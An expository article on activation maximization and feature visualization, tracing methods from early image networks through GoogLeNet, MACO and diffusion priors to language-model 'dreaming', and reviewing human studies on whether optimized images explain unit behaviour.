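# Activation maximization and feature visualization, from image models to language models

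## Units, activations and the search for the strongest input

Activation maximization is a technique for studying trained neural networks. A researcher picks a quantity inside the network, searches for the input that maximizes it, and inspects that input for clues about what the quantity detects. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the name. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares the technique to a neuroscience experiment from the 1950s, in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain orientation. With an artificial network, the experimenter also knows every connection and can compute a better stimulus instead of guessing at one.

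When researchers use activation maximization for interpretation, they usually call it *feature visualization*, and they add constraints that keep the input readable. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) prefer the term "dreaming" for text because a prompt has no visual content.

### Networks, inputs and units

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of intermediate numbers. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer below, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights. They are fixed after that, so every intermediate number depends only on the input.

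A *unit* is any quantity inside a model that a researcher chooses to study, and its *activation* is its value for a given input, written f(x) for input x. Researchers use these terms loosely (Nguyen and colleagues use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably), but this matters little because the method requires only a number that depends on the input.

An image enters a network as an array of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. CaffeNet, an image classifier common in the early experiments, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour channels, or 154,587 numbers. Any of these numbers can go up or down slightly, and the result is still an image.

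For a language model, software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from the model's fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's *embedding*, a row of numbers in a large table that has one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, by this table gives the same row. This form of the lookup becomes important when using gradients. A unit in a language model normally has a separate activation at each token position, so the researcher also has to choose which position to use. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025), for example, uses the activation at the last token.

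Most current language models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer carries a vector called the *residual stream* through all its layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

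If one rotated the space of residual stream vectors, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no more reason to expect the seventeenth entry of the residual stream to be meaningful than any other *direction* in that space. To treat a direction as a unit, a researcher chooses a vector v and defines the activation as the dot product v · h(x), where h(x) is the model's internal vector for input x. The activation is large when h(x) extends far along v. A single neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere.

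There is more reason to study individual neurons in the model's other layers, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Many of these neurons are still *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a neuron in an image network that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes this as a hypothesis for large language models, and cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Whatever the cause, polysemantic neurons are a problem for activation maximization because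 the single strongest input might show only one of the things a neuron responds to, such as a cat for the animal-and-car neuron.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to understand. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of fixed directions, one for each entry of z, weighted by those entries. In the standard version, training minimizes

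‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, and so pushes most of them to zero; λ sets how hard it pushes. A *sparse autoencoder latent* is one item in this dictionary of directions, and its activation is the corresponding entry of z.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that latents score higher on average than neurons in automated tests of interpretability. But latents only approximate the model's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. The model's predictions deteriorated to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Latents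 are therefore promising candidates for units with a single meaning, but any given latent may not have one.

### Gradient ascent on the input

With the weights frozen, the central problem takes one line:

x* = argmax f(x)

In words, x* is the input at which the activation f(x) is highest. For a deep network no formula gives x* directly, so the usual approach starts from some input, often random noise, and improves it in small steps. The guide is the gradient ∇f(x), a list with one entry for each number in the input. Each entry is the rate at which f rises as that number increases. Gradient ascent repeats the update

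x ← x + η∇f(x)

where η is the step size, a small positive number that experimenters choose by trial.

A toy unit with two inputs might have the activation f(x₁, x₂) = 6x₁ + 2x₂ − x₁² − x₂². Its gradient is (6 − 2x₁, 2 − 2x₂). At the starting point (0, 0), the activation is 0 and the gradient is (6, 2). With a step size of η = 0.25, the first step adds (1.5, 0.5) and the activation rises to 7.5. The gradient is now (3, 1), so the second step leads to (2.25, 0.75), where the activation is 9.375. The third step reaches (2.625, 0.875), where it is about 9.84. The steps shrink with the gradient as the search approaches (3, 1), where the gradient is zero and the activation is 10. The procedure is the same for an image network, but with 154,587 input numbers instead of two.

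Activation maximization uses nearly the same arithmetic as training a network, but it adjusts the input while the weights stay fixed, instead of adjusting the weights while the data stay fixed.

Unlike the toy example, a real unit's activation can have many separate peaks, and gradient ascent climbs whichever one is near the starting point. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit on small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also had to stop the input from growing without limit, since scaling up the pixels can keep increasing a neuron's weighted sum. They did this by rescaling the image to a fixed norm, or overall size, after every step. With the norm fixed, the best image for a first-layer neuron can be calculated exactly and is proportional to the neuron's weights.

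Larger image networks need further constraints, because an unrestricted search tends to produce noise that strongly activates the unit but has no recognizable content. Text has a more basic difficulty, since tokens are discrete and none lies partway between two words.

### Dataset search, and the case for optimizing

A much simpler way to find inputs that strongly activate a unit is *dataset search*, which runs the model over a large corpus, records the unit's activation on each example, and keeps the examples with the highest values. Erhan and colleagues treated this as the obvious first thing to try, and it remains the standard method for language models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automated explanations, extracts the ten highest-activating sentences for each latent and uses them to produce a written explanation. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a format that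 shows each token with its activation, on a scale such as 0 to 10, so that a reader or another language model can see where in the sentence the unit responded.

Dataset search is more efficient for large surveys because one pass over a corpus covers thousands of units, whereas optimization has to be run separately for each. Thompson and colleagues note that optimization is more efficient when only a few units are of interest.

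Part of the argument for optimizing an input is that a corpus may not contain the strongest one. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, that responds to "i.e." and to "for example". By optimizing the input, they found that "i.e. for example" excites it even more strongly, a combination that their dataset search did not turn up. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) gives an idea of how common such gaps are. It tests a model that takes a direction as input and writes texts meant to activate it. On 512 sparse autoencoder latents, the best of eight such texts beat the highest activation in a corpus of 10 million tokens for 31% of the latents, so the corpus lacked the strongest input for at least those. But 10 million tokens is a small corpus by the standards of language models, and a bigger one would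 presumably contain stronger inputs for some of them. For 11% of the latents, none of the eight texts activated the latent at all.

The other argument for optimizing an input is that things that occur together in the world also occur together in a dataset. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit fires for a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph doesn't show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. In text, a topic may occur together with a particular language or sentence style. Olah and colleagues give this as their main reason for optimizing, since building an input from scratch does not favor adding a branch unless the branch itself raises the activation.

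Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that searching a single corpus for a neuron's strongest inputs can be badly misleading. They looked up the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. In a collection of questions from Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and then recounted an event. In a sample of novels, they described characters pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Researchers who each searched a different one of these corpora would have reached confident but quite different accounts of the neuron.

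Neuron 221 was typical. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of ten sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of sets of ten random sentences. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four corpora. Random directions did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of the sets. Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another, and that each corpus occupies its own region of the space. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit detects that pattern.

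A more recent case shows the same kind of error in a written explanation. Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts sparse autoencoder latents with automatically generated descriptions. As far as *Circuit Insights* could establish, its method starts from the top-activating examples. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines a latent that the site describes as related to web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description did not activate the latent at all, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. The paper selected this single example to display its own method, but writing new text that fits an explanation and checking whether the unit fires is a good test.

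As Olah and colleagues acknowledge, dataset examples have the advantage of covering the whole range from weak to strong activation with natural variety, while an optimizer usually produces one extreme case. Dataset examples are also things that somebody actually wrote or photographed, whereas an optimizer's output need not resemble anything people produce. Hardly anyone writes "i.e. for example", and the neuron's strong reaction to it has two possible explanations. The neuron may detect the introduction of an example, and the prompt combines two of the usual signals. Or the prompt may be an odd combination that raises the activation but has little to do with what the neuron does on normal text. The activation is equally high in either case, so it is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The same uncertainty applies to every input that a search produces, since it may show what the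 unit responds to or only something that happens to excite it.

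## Images optimized from noise in GoogLeNet

### Digits, ImageNet classes and DeepDream

Erhan and colleagues made the first optimized images at small sizes, 28 by 28 pixels for handwritten digits and 12 by 12 for patches of natural images. Some third-layer units in the digit networks produced patterns that looked like distorted digits, and some units in the patch networks detected corners. To check whether each pattern was specific to its unit, the researchers fed it to the other units in the layer, and found that most patterns mainly excited their own unit. But with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different random starts no longer led to the same pattern. The researchers suspected that larger images were too varied for the method, and hoped that it would work with convolutional networks.

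A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, a filter, at every position in the image. The grid of outputs from one filter is a *channel*, and each number in that grid is a neuron. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the method to a network of this kind, which they had trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labelled classes. Since each class had its own output unit, they knew in advance what each of these units was supposed to detect. They maximized

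S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the network's score for class c on image I, and the second term penalizes extreme pixel values. The search started from an image of zeros, and at the end they added back the average training image. The results were recognizable, though a single image tended to jumble together several views of the object.

A penalty on overall size does little against faint, fine-grained noise, so researchers spent the next few years developing better constraints. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new ones to get clearer images. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) described trying to turn random noise into a banana. Gradient ascent alone worked badly, but it worked much better when they required the image to share some statistics with natural images, such as a correlation between neighbouring pixels. In an early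 example of what the method can reveal, their images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached, possibly because the training photographs had rarely shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

*Inceptionism* is better known for a different experiment, which started from an ordinary photograph and amplified whatever a chosen layer already responded to. Clouds that looked slightly like birds became detailed birds, and horizons filled with towers and pagodas. Mordvintsev and colleagues released the code two weeks later in *DeepDream* (2015). According to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), DeepDream grew into a small art movement, while the research moved from whole layers to individual neurons.

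### A generator in place of penalties

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced most of the hand-designed constraints with a second network. This was an image generator G, which takes a list of numbers, or code, and outputs a picture. Dosovitskiy and another of the coauthors, Thomas Brox, had earlier trained it to reconstruct photographs from the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet, partly by making it compete with a network that learned to tell its pictures from real ones. The search then runs over codes instead of pixels:

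y* = argmax f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The gradient passes from the unit back through the picture and the generator to the code y, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. The search can only return pictures the generator can produce. Nguyen and his coauthors also clipped each entry of the code to a range based on real photographs, which improved the pictures substantially.

The pictures look almost real, which makes it hard to know how much of them comes from the unit and how much from the generator. To find out, they trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, half of them ordinary and half altered. The altered classes contained photographs cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for one network, photographs with swapped colour channels for another, and blurred photographs for the third. The same generator then produced pictures for the altered classes that were cut up, wrongly coloured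 or washed out, matching each network's training images, so it was not simply making every picture look like an ordinary photograph.

A related test concerned classes whose optimized images showed patches of texture instead of a whole object. Only 3% of the training photographs of tabby cats showed the cat in a standard pose. When the researchers moved those photographs into their own class and retrained the network, the optimized images for the new class showed whole cats standing and facing forward. The lack of a whole animal in the original optimized images therefore seems to reflect what the unit had learned.

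The generator produced worse pictures for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet, whose layers it had learned to invert, and worse ones again for ResNet, whose design differs more from CaffeNet's. Faces of people and animals came out badly even on CaffeNet. The researchers chose their settings by looking for the best pictures, having found no correlation between how recognizable a picture was and how strongly it activated the unit. A clear picture therefore doesn't show that the search found an image that strongly activates the unit.

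### Choosing what to maximize

The fullest account of the method is *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. They worked on GoogLeNet, a 22-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and went back to optimizing the image without a generator. The first decision is what to maximize:

| Objective | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position |
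| Channel | One channel's activation over all positions |
| Layer (DeepDream) | The squares of all activations in a layer, added up |
| Class score | A class's output before the softmax |
| Class probability | The same output after the softmax |

A neuron at one position depends on only part of the image, so the pattern appears only there. The channel objective, which Olah and his coauthors used for most of their images, rewards the pattern wherever it appears and tends to fill the whole image with copies of it. DeepDream turns clouds into birds because its layer objective squares each activation. The gradient of a² is 2a∇a, so each unit changes the image in proportion to how active it already is. A unit that responds weakly to a birdlike cloud makes the cloud slightly more birdlike, which makes the unit respond more strongly and change the image more at the next step.

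The last two objectives differ by one operation. The softmax turns class scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

The probability P_c can rise because the score S_c rises or because the other scores fall. If three classes all score 2, each has a probability of one third. If the search then lowers two of the scores to −3, the third class's probability rises to almost 99%, although the image contains no more evidence for that class than before. Simonyan and colleagues chose the raw scores for this reason, and got poor images when they tried maximizing probabilities. Olah and colleagues also got better images from raw scores but were less sure why, since the softmax may also be hard to optimize through. They add that maximizing probabilities makes sense when a strong generative model constrains the image.

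### Why plain ascent produces noise

The obvious procedure is to start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient of the chosen objective. On GoogLeNet, this produces high-frequency patterns that strongly activate the unit but do not look like anything recognizable. Tuning the step size does not help. If the optimization runs long enough, some of what the unit detects in real photographs usually appears, but the high-frequency patterns still dominate the image.

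Part of the cause is how these networks shrink an image as it passes through their layers. Many layers use a stride, so the filter moves two or more pixels at a time. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row. Its first position covers pixels 0, 1 and 2, and the next covers pixels 2, 3 and 4. Away from the edges, every even pixel falls under two positions and every odd pixel under one. In two dimensions, some pixels fall under four positions and others under only one. When the gradient travels back through the layer, pixels with more coverage tend to collect larger values, which gives the gradient a checkerboard texture. Each gradient step adds some of that texture to the image. Pooling layers, which summarize small blocks of activations, have a similar effect. Olah and colleagues consider this an important part of the explanation but say they do not fully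 understand why the patterns form.

The number of pixels matters too. Suppose an image consists of 150,000 numbers and the activation changes by an average of 0.01 per unit change in each. Moving every number by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation would raise it by about 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 15, as long as the rates stay roughly constant. Each pixel's change is too small to see, but together the changes can raise the activation more than a large, visible object would.

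Adversarial examples, which rely on the same arithmetic, are inputs altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. One way to make them is to take a photograph and follow the gradient of a wrong class's score for a few steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) points out that this is close to activation maximization. The main differences are that the search starts from a photograph and stays near it. Networks that resist adversarial examples also produce fewer of these noisy patterns under activation maximization, which suggests a common cause.

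The noise is a valid result of the search, since it does raise the unit's activation. But such patterns never appear in photographs, so we can learn little from them about what the unit normally responds to.

### Constraints, from weak to strong

Olah and colleagues place the possible remedies on a range from unconstrained search, which returns something like an adversarial example, to dataset search, which returns real photographs with misleading correlations. Images closer to the dataset end are more realistic, but it is harder to tell which part of them activates the unit.

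The weakest constraints penalize high frequencies, which are patterns that alternate over a few pixels. One constraint, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and subtracts the total from the objective. Another blurs the image slightly after each step. Both remove noise, but they also soften edges, which are high-frequency too and are often what a unit detects. Some researchers switched to a bilateral filter, which blurs the image but preserves strong edges, and this helped a little.

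Another family of constraints randomly shifts the image by a few pixels, rotates it by a few degrees or rescales it slightly before each gradient step. In effect, the search maximizes the average activation over many slightly different copies, which lowers the score of fine noise. If black and white stripes alternate from one pixel to the next, a shift of one pixel swaps every black stripe with a white one, whereas a shape fifty pixels wide hardly changes. Even small random changes are very effective, especially when combined with a frequency penalty.

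The random transformations lower the activation that the optimized images reach. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) measured this on FlexiViT, a more recent image classifier. The 2017 method reached an average class score of 3.22 with the transformations and 12.4 without them, but the images made without them were further from real photographs. Deeper networks tend to need more and larger transformations.

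Learned priors, such as the 2016 generator, are the strongest of the three families. Instead of a generator, a researcher can use a model that estimates how probable an image is, and climb the gradient of that estimate along with the gradient of the activation. For text, a penalty on wording to which a language model assigns low probability serves a similar purpose. Learned priors give the most photographic results, but a very good one makes the optimization resemble a search through the dataset. If the generator was trained only on pictures of birds on branches, it may draw a branch whether or not the unit responds to it.

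### Optimizing in a decorrelated Fourier basis

Some experimenters had noticed that blurring the gradient instead of the image helped. This method is harder to place on the range, because fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps pushing toward it. Olah and colleagues recognized it as a case of *preconditioning*, which means optimizing the same function but measuring distances differently.

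An image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate between neighbouring pixels. The Fourier transform gives the strength and position of each wave. In natural images, the broad waves are much stronger. The 2017 method stores the image as a list z of wave coefficients, scaled so that a typical photograph would have about equal energy at every frequency, and the search adjusts z. Red, green and blue values usually rise and fall together, so the method also replaces them with uncorrelated combinations, based on colour correlations measured in the training set.

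To see what this does, write the image as x = Az, where the matrix A turns coefficients into pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀ∇f(x). A step of size η in z therefore changes the image by

Δx = ηAAᵀ∇f(x)

whereas ordinary gradient ascent changes it by η∇f(x). Because A is invertible, AAᵀ∇f(x) is zero only where ∇f(x) is zero. The two searches thus have exactly the same peaks. What differs is the direction of each step, and with it the peak that a given starting point leads to.

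Suppose, for example, that two numbers describe an image, the amount of a broad shape and the amount of fine stripes, and that the activation initially rises by 1 per unit of shape and by 3 per unit of stripes. Plain ascent moves three times as far towards stripes as towards shape. Now suppose that the search controls the stripes through a variable, each unit of which adds only 0.1 units of stripes. The stripe part of each step shrinks by a factor of 0.1² = 0.01, so the search moves about 33 times as far towards shape as towards stripes. If the activation has one peak at a stripy image and another at an image with a clear shape, plain ascent will probably climb the stripy peak and the rescaled search the other one, although the peaks are in the same places for both.

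Olah and his coauthors found that images developed faster and looked much better in the Fourier basis, though they warn that a completely fair comparison is difficult. They could not determine whether the basis only speeds up the search or also changes which images it reaches. The activation was still rising slowly as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the ordinary search might eventually reach similar images. But the Fourier basis reduced high-frequency patterns even without any other constraint.

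Their standard recipe combines this basis with random transformations. Each step builds the image from its coefficients, pads it by 16 pixels and shifts it by up to 16 pixels. It then rescales the image by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. The network processes the result, and backpropagation through all these operations gives the gradient of the objective with respect to the coefficients. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each coefficient separately, then updates the coefficients with a learning rate of 0.05. Each image takes 2,560 steps.

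### Several images for one unit

Even a clean image shows only one peak in a unit's activation, and the unit may respond to other things. Earlier researchers had tried to find these by grouping the photographs that activated the unit most and starting a separate optimization from each group. *Feature Visualization* uses a simpler method that needs no photographs. It optimizes several images at once and adds a *diversity term* to the objective, which favors sets of images that differ from one another.

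Comparing pixels would be a poor way to measure difference, because the same dog in another corner of the image would count as new. The authors borrowed a measure from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. For each image they compute a matrix G with one row and one column per channel in a layer:

G_ij = Σ over positions (x, y) of a_i(x, y) · a_j(x, y)

where a_i(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y). An entry is large when two channels are active in the same places. Adding over positions discards most of the information about where things are, and what remains is close to a description of texture. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between these matrices, added up over all pairs of images.

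The best example is unit 143 in GoogLeNet's mixed4a layer. Ordinary optimization produced an image with two eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head, and a researcher with only this image would reasonably have concluded that the unit detects dog heads. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, but all of them had a fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with it detecting fur, and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. A unit in a later layer was also found to respond to several types of ball.

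The diverse images for unit 55 in layer mixed4e, a polysemantic neuron, showed cats, foxes and cars. No broader description covers all three the way "fur" covered the images for unit 143. Olah and his coauthors took this as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong units to study.

The diversity term can also create differences unrelated to the unit. It sometimes made eyes appear where they did not belong, and it didn't cleanly separate types of ball, such as soccer balls and tennis balls. An unexpected object in one of the images may come from the unit or from the diversity term. In the fur example, the photographs served as a check on which it was.

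### Two units at once

Combinations of neurons may be the right units if single neurons are not. They are easy to visualize, since the optimizer can maximize any sum of activations. When Olah and colleagues optimized an image for a black-and-white neuron and a mosaic neuron together, they got a black-and-white mosaic. They also shifted the objective gradually from one neuron to another, adding a term that kept the images aligned so that objects changed smoothly. Random directions in activation space often gave interpretable images too, but less often than single neurons did. The researchers had no good method for choosing which of the countless combinations to look at.

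Simply adding two activations can fail when one unit is easier to excite. Nguyen and colleagues ran into this in their 2016 work with the generator. A search for "bell pepper" plus "candle" could end in a picture of a bell pepper with no candle. They added a penalty on the difference between the two activations:

f₁ + f₂ − λ‖y‖ − γ|f₁ − f₂|

If γ is large enough, raising only f₁ now gains nothing beyond a certain point. Some of the resulting pictures were simply hybrids, such as a small bird with gazelle horns. Others showed an aspect of a unit that was missing from the picture optimized for that unit alone. Combining lobster with candles produced people eating lobster at a table, and combining prison with candles produced a prison at night. The pictures were partly meant as art, and readers were left to judge them.

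### Newer networks and newer priors

The 2017 recipe works less well on many networks newer than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Fel and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They averaged the frequency spectra of the optimized images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found far more high-frequency energy than in real photographs. Older networks had not shown this excess. Scaling the Fourier coefficients discourages high frequencies but doesn't remove them, and in these newer networks the gradient is evidently strong enough to bring them back.

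Their remedy, magnitude-constrained optimization or MACO, forbids it altogether. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and lets the search change only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, r is the fixed magnitudes and φ is the phases. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so optimizing only the phases can still produce recognizable images, while the fixed magnitudes prevent an excess of fine noise. This method also removes the penalty weights that experimenters previously had to tune. The only random transformations left are a crop that keeps about a quarter of the image on average and added noise.

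Fel and colleagues compared the methods by showing the optimized images to six other classifiers. For images made from a ResNet, these classifiers recognized the intended class in 82% to 97% of cases with MACO and in 20% to 64% with the 2017 recipe. They also asked 174 people to look at a unit's optimized images and then predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate it more. MACO images helped, but images from the 2017 recipe did not help significantly more than seeing no images at all. The transformations that MACO retains still reduce the activation. Without them, the class score on FlexiViT more than doubled, but the images again moved away from real photographs. MACO also cannot show a unit's response to anything that departs from the usual spectrum of natural images, a limit that Fel and colleagues acknowledge.

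The older method still works to some extent on newer networks. Zhu and Cangelosi used a version of it on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and got red-and-black spotted patterns for the "ladybug" class from all four. The transformer's images were more diffuse than those from the convolutional networks. Zhu and Cangelosi judged the images by eye, so their results don't contradict the finding that people learned little from such images.

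MACO remains in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses it to make an image that excites the six neurons that contribute most to a classifier's decision, then looks for words that match the image. The paper also tests whether the classifier assigns the new image to the same class as the original photograph. The classes matched 92% of the time for a ResNet-50 but only 11% for a vision transformer. Replacing the neurons with sparse autoencoder latents raised the transformer's figure to 99% and lowered the ResNet-50's to 83%. A good image constraint was evidently not enough for the transformer, and the result depended mostly on the choice of unit.

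Other recent methods return to stronger priors. *VITAL* (2025) optimizes the image so that the network's internal activations on it are distributed like those on real images, and reports clearer results than MACO in two user studies. Several others use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the diffusion model Stable Diffusion draw pictures that activate a chosen class in a classifier. The language model BERT fills in the blanks of a template, Stable Diffusion draws the resulting prompt, and the classifier processes the picture. A technique called Gumbel-softmax lets the gradient pass through the choice of words, so the search can adjust a set of vectors that influence how BERT fills the blanks. But the gradient that reaches these vectors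 is so weak that the search barely works without help. *DEXTER* therefore adds a second objective, which adjusts the same vectors so that BERT, whose own weights stay fixed, favours the words that have done best so far. With this objective, an average of 75 in 100 pictures activated the target class, compared with 12 without it. Using the class name as the prompt achieved 65, so the search improved on that by 10. It helped most for classes that the classifier recognizes by incidental features, where the score rose from 43 to 63. For one classifier's "dog sled" class, the prompts and pictures indicated that none of the five most active features involved a sled.

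A prompt can only express what words can describe, and many units respond to things that have no name. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, raise this objection, along with one against optimizing single images at all. In a space with very many dimensions, the most probable point can look nothing like a typical one. If every pixel is random with an average of grey, for example, the single most probable image is a uniform grey rectangle, yet practically every image one draws is speckled. In the same way, the image with the best combination of high activation and naturalness may be a freak. They propose to draw samples from the distribution

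q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βf(x))

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images, as a diffusion model has learned it, and β sets how strongly to favour images that activate the unit. In practice they add a little of the activation's gradient at every denoising step. They compared the method with MACO and with an earlier prompt-based method on 100 sparse autoencoder features of the vision model DINOv3, at roughly equal activations. Four people, who did not know which method had made which images, rated how clearly each set of four conveyed a shared concept on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, and the other two 1.92 and 1.95. This is a small panel, and clear images are what a strong prior produces most readily. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that it may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the model.

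The classical constraints also help inside a diffusion model. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) visualized units of Stable Diffusion. The search had to start from an image that the model had generated with the target unit turned up, because every search from other starts collapsed into high-frequency noise. Individual channels mostly gave confusing images, such as a mixture of eyes, paws and feathers, while many sparse autoencoder latents gave clear ones. One latent produced delicate strokes running from top left to bottom right, and the dataset images that activated it shared that diagonal layout and little else. Both the clear image and the confusing one pushed their units beyond the activations seen in normal operation. The latent reached 10.6, although it had not normally exceeded about 4, and the channel with the paws and feathers reached 14.3, against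 a normal range of 3 to 5.

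## Tests of whether optimized images explain image networks

For about ten years, researchers judged optimized images mainly by looking at them. Then a group in Tübingen began measuring whether the images help people predict how a unit will respond.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two photographs and asked which one would strongly activate a given channel of GoogLeNet. One photograph came from the top of the channel's range on ImageNet and the other from the bottom. To guide them, participants had nine images that strongly activate the channel and nine that activate it least. In some trials these were optimized images made with the 2017 method, and in others they were photographs. Guessing would be right half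 the time.

Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimized images and in 92% with photographs. Without a guide, they did little better than guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. This experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 found a larger gap, with 72% correct for optimized images and 91% for photographs. When the guide was a single image, the figures were about 65% and 73%. The researchers included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised by how well participants did with them.

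People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than people who were not. Accuracy was only slightly higher on channels that Olah and colleagues had singled out as especially interpretable than on random ones.

Testing people on photographs might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations, but Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain how units behave on natural images. A more serious problem is that people can do well on the task while making the mistake that optimized images are supposed to prevent. Suppose a unit detects birds, and most birds in ImageNet are sitting on branches. Someone who concludes from the top photographs that the unit detects branches will still choose correctly nearly every time, because the right answer usually has a branch in it too.

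Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that could expose this mistake. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered up. They positioned one square to minimize the unit's activation and the other to maximize it. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Suppose the photograph shows a bird and a branch, and the unit detects birds. Covering the bird should lower the activation much more than covering the branch, so a person who believes the unit detects branches should tend to choose the wrong copy.

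The study compared five conditions, with 50 crowdworkers in each. Crowdworkers chose correctly about 67% of the time whether their guide was optimized images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Those with no guide chose correctly 60% of the time. Simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well as the guides. For example, always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible would have been right 63% of the time.

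The study did not support the claim that optimized images separate causes from correlations better than photographs do. But the task may have been too hard to reveal a difference. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers. A fixed-size square also can't neatly cover whatever part of a photograph matters to a unit. The best guide added only seven points, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference between guides.

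Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the original task on a much larger scale, with nine networks, 767 units and more than 130,000 responses. Photographs were more helpful than optimized images for every network on which they tested both. They made no optimized images for the two vision transformers because they knew of no method they considered sound. Optimized images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but photographs were still far more helpful for both.

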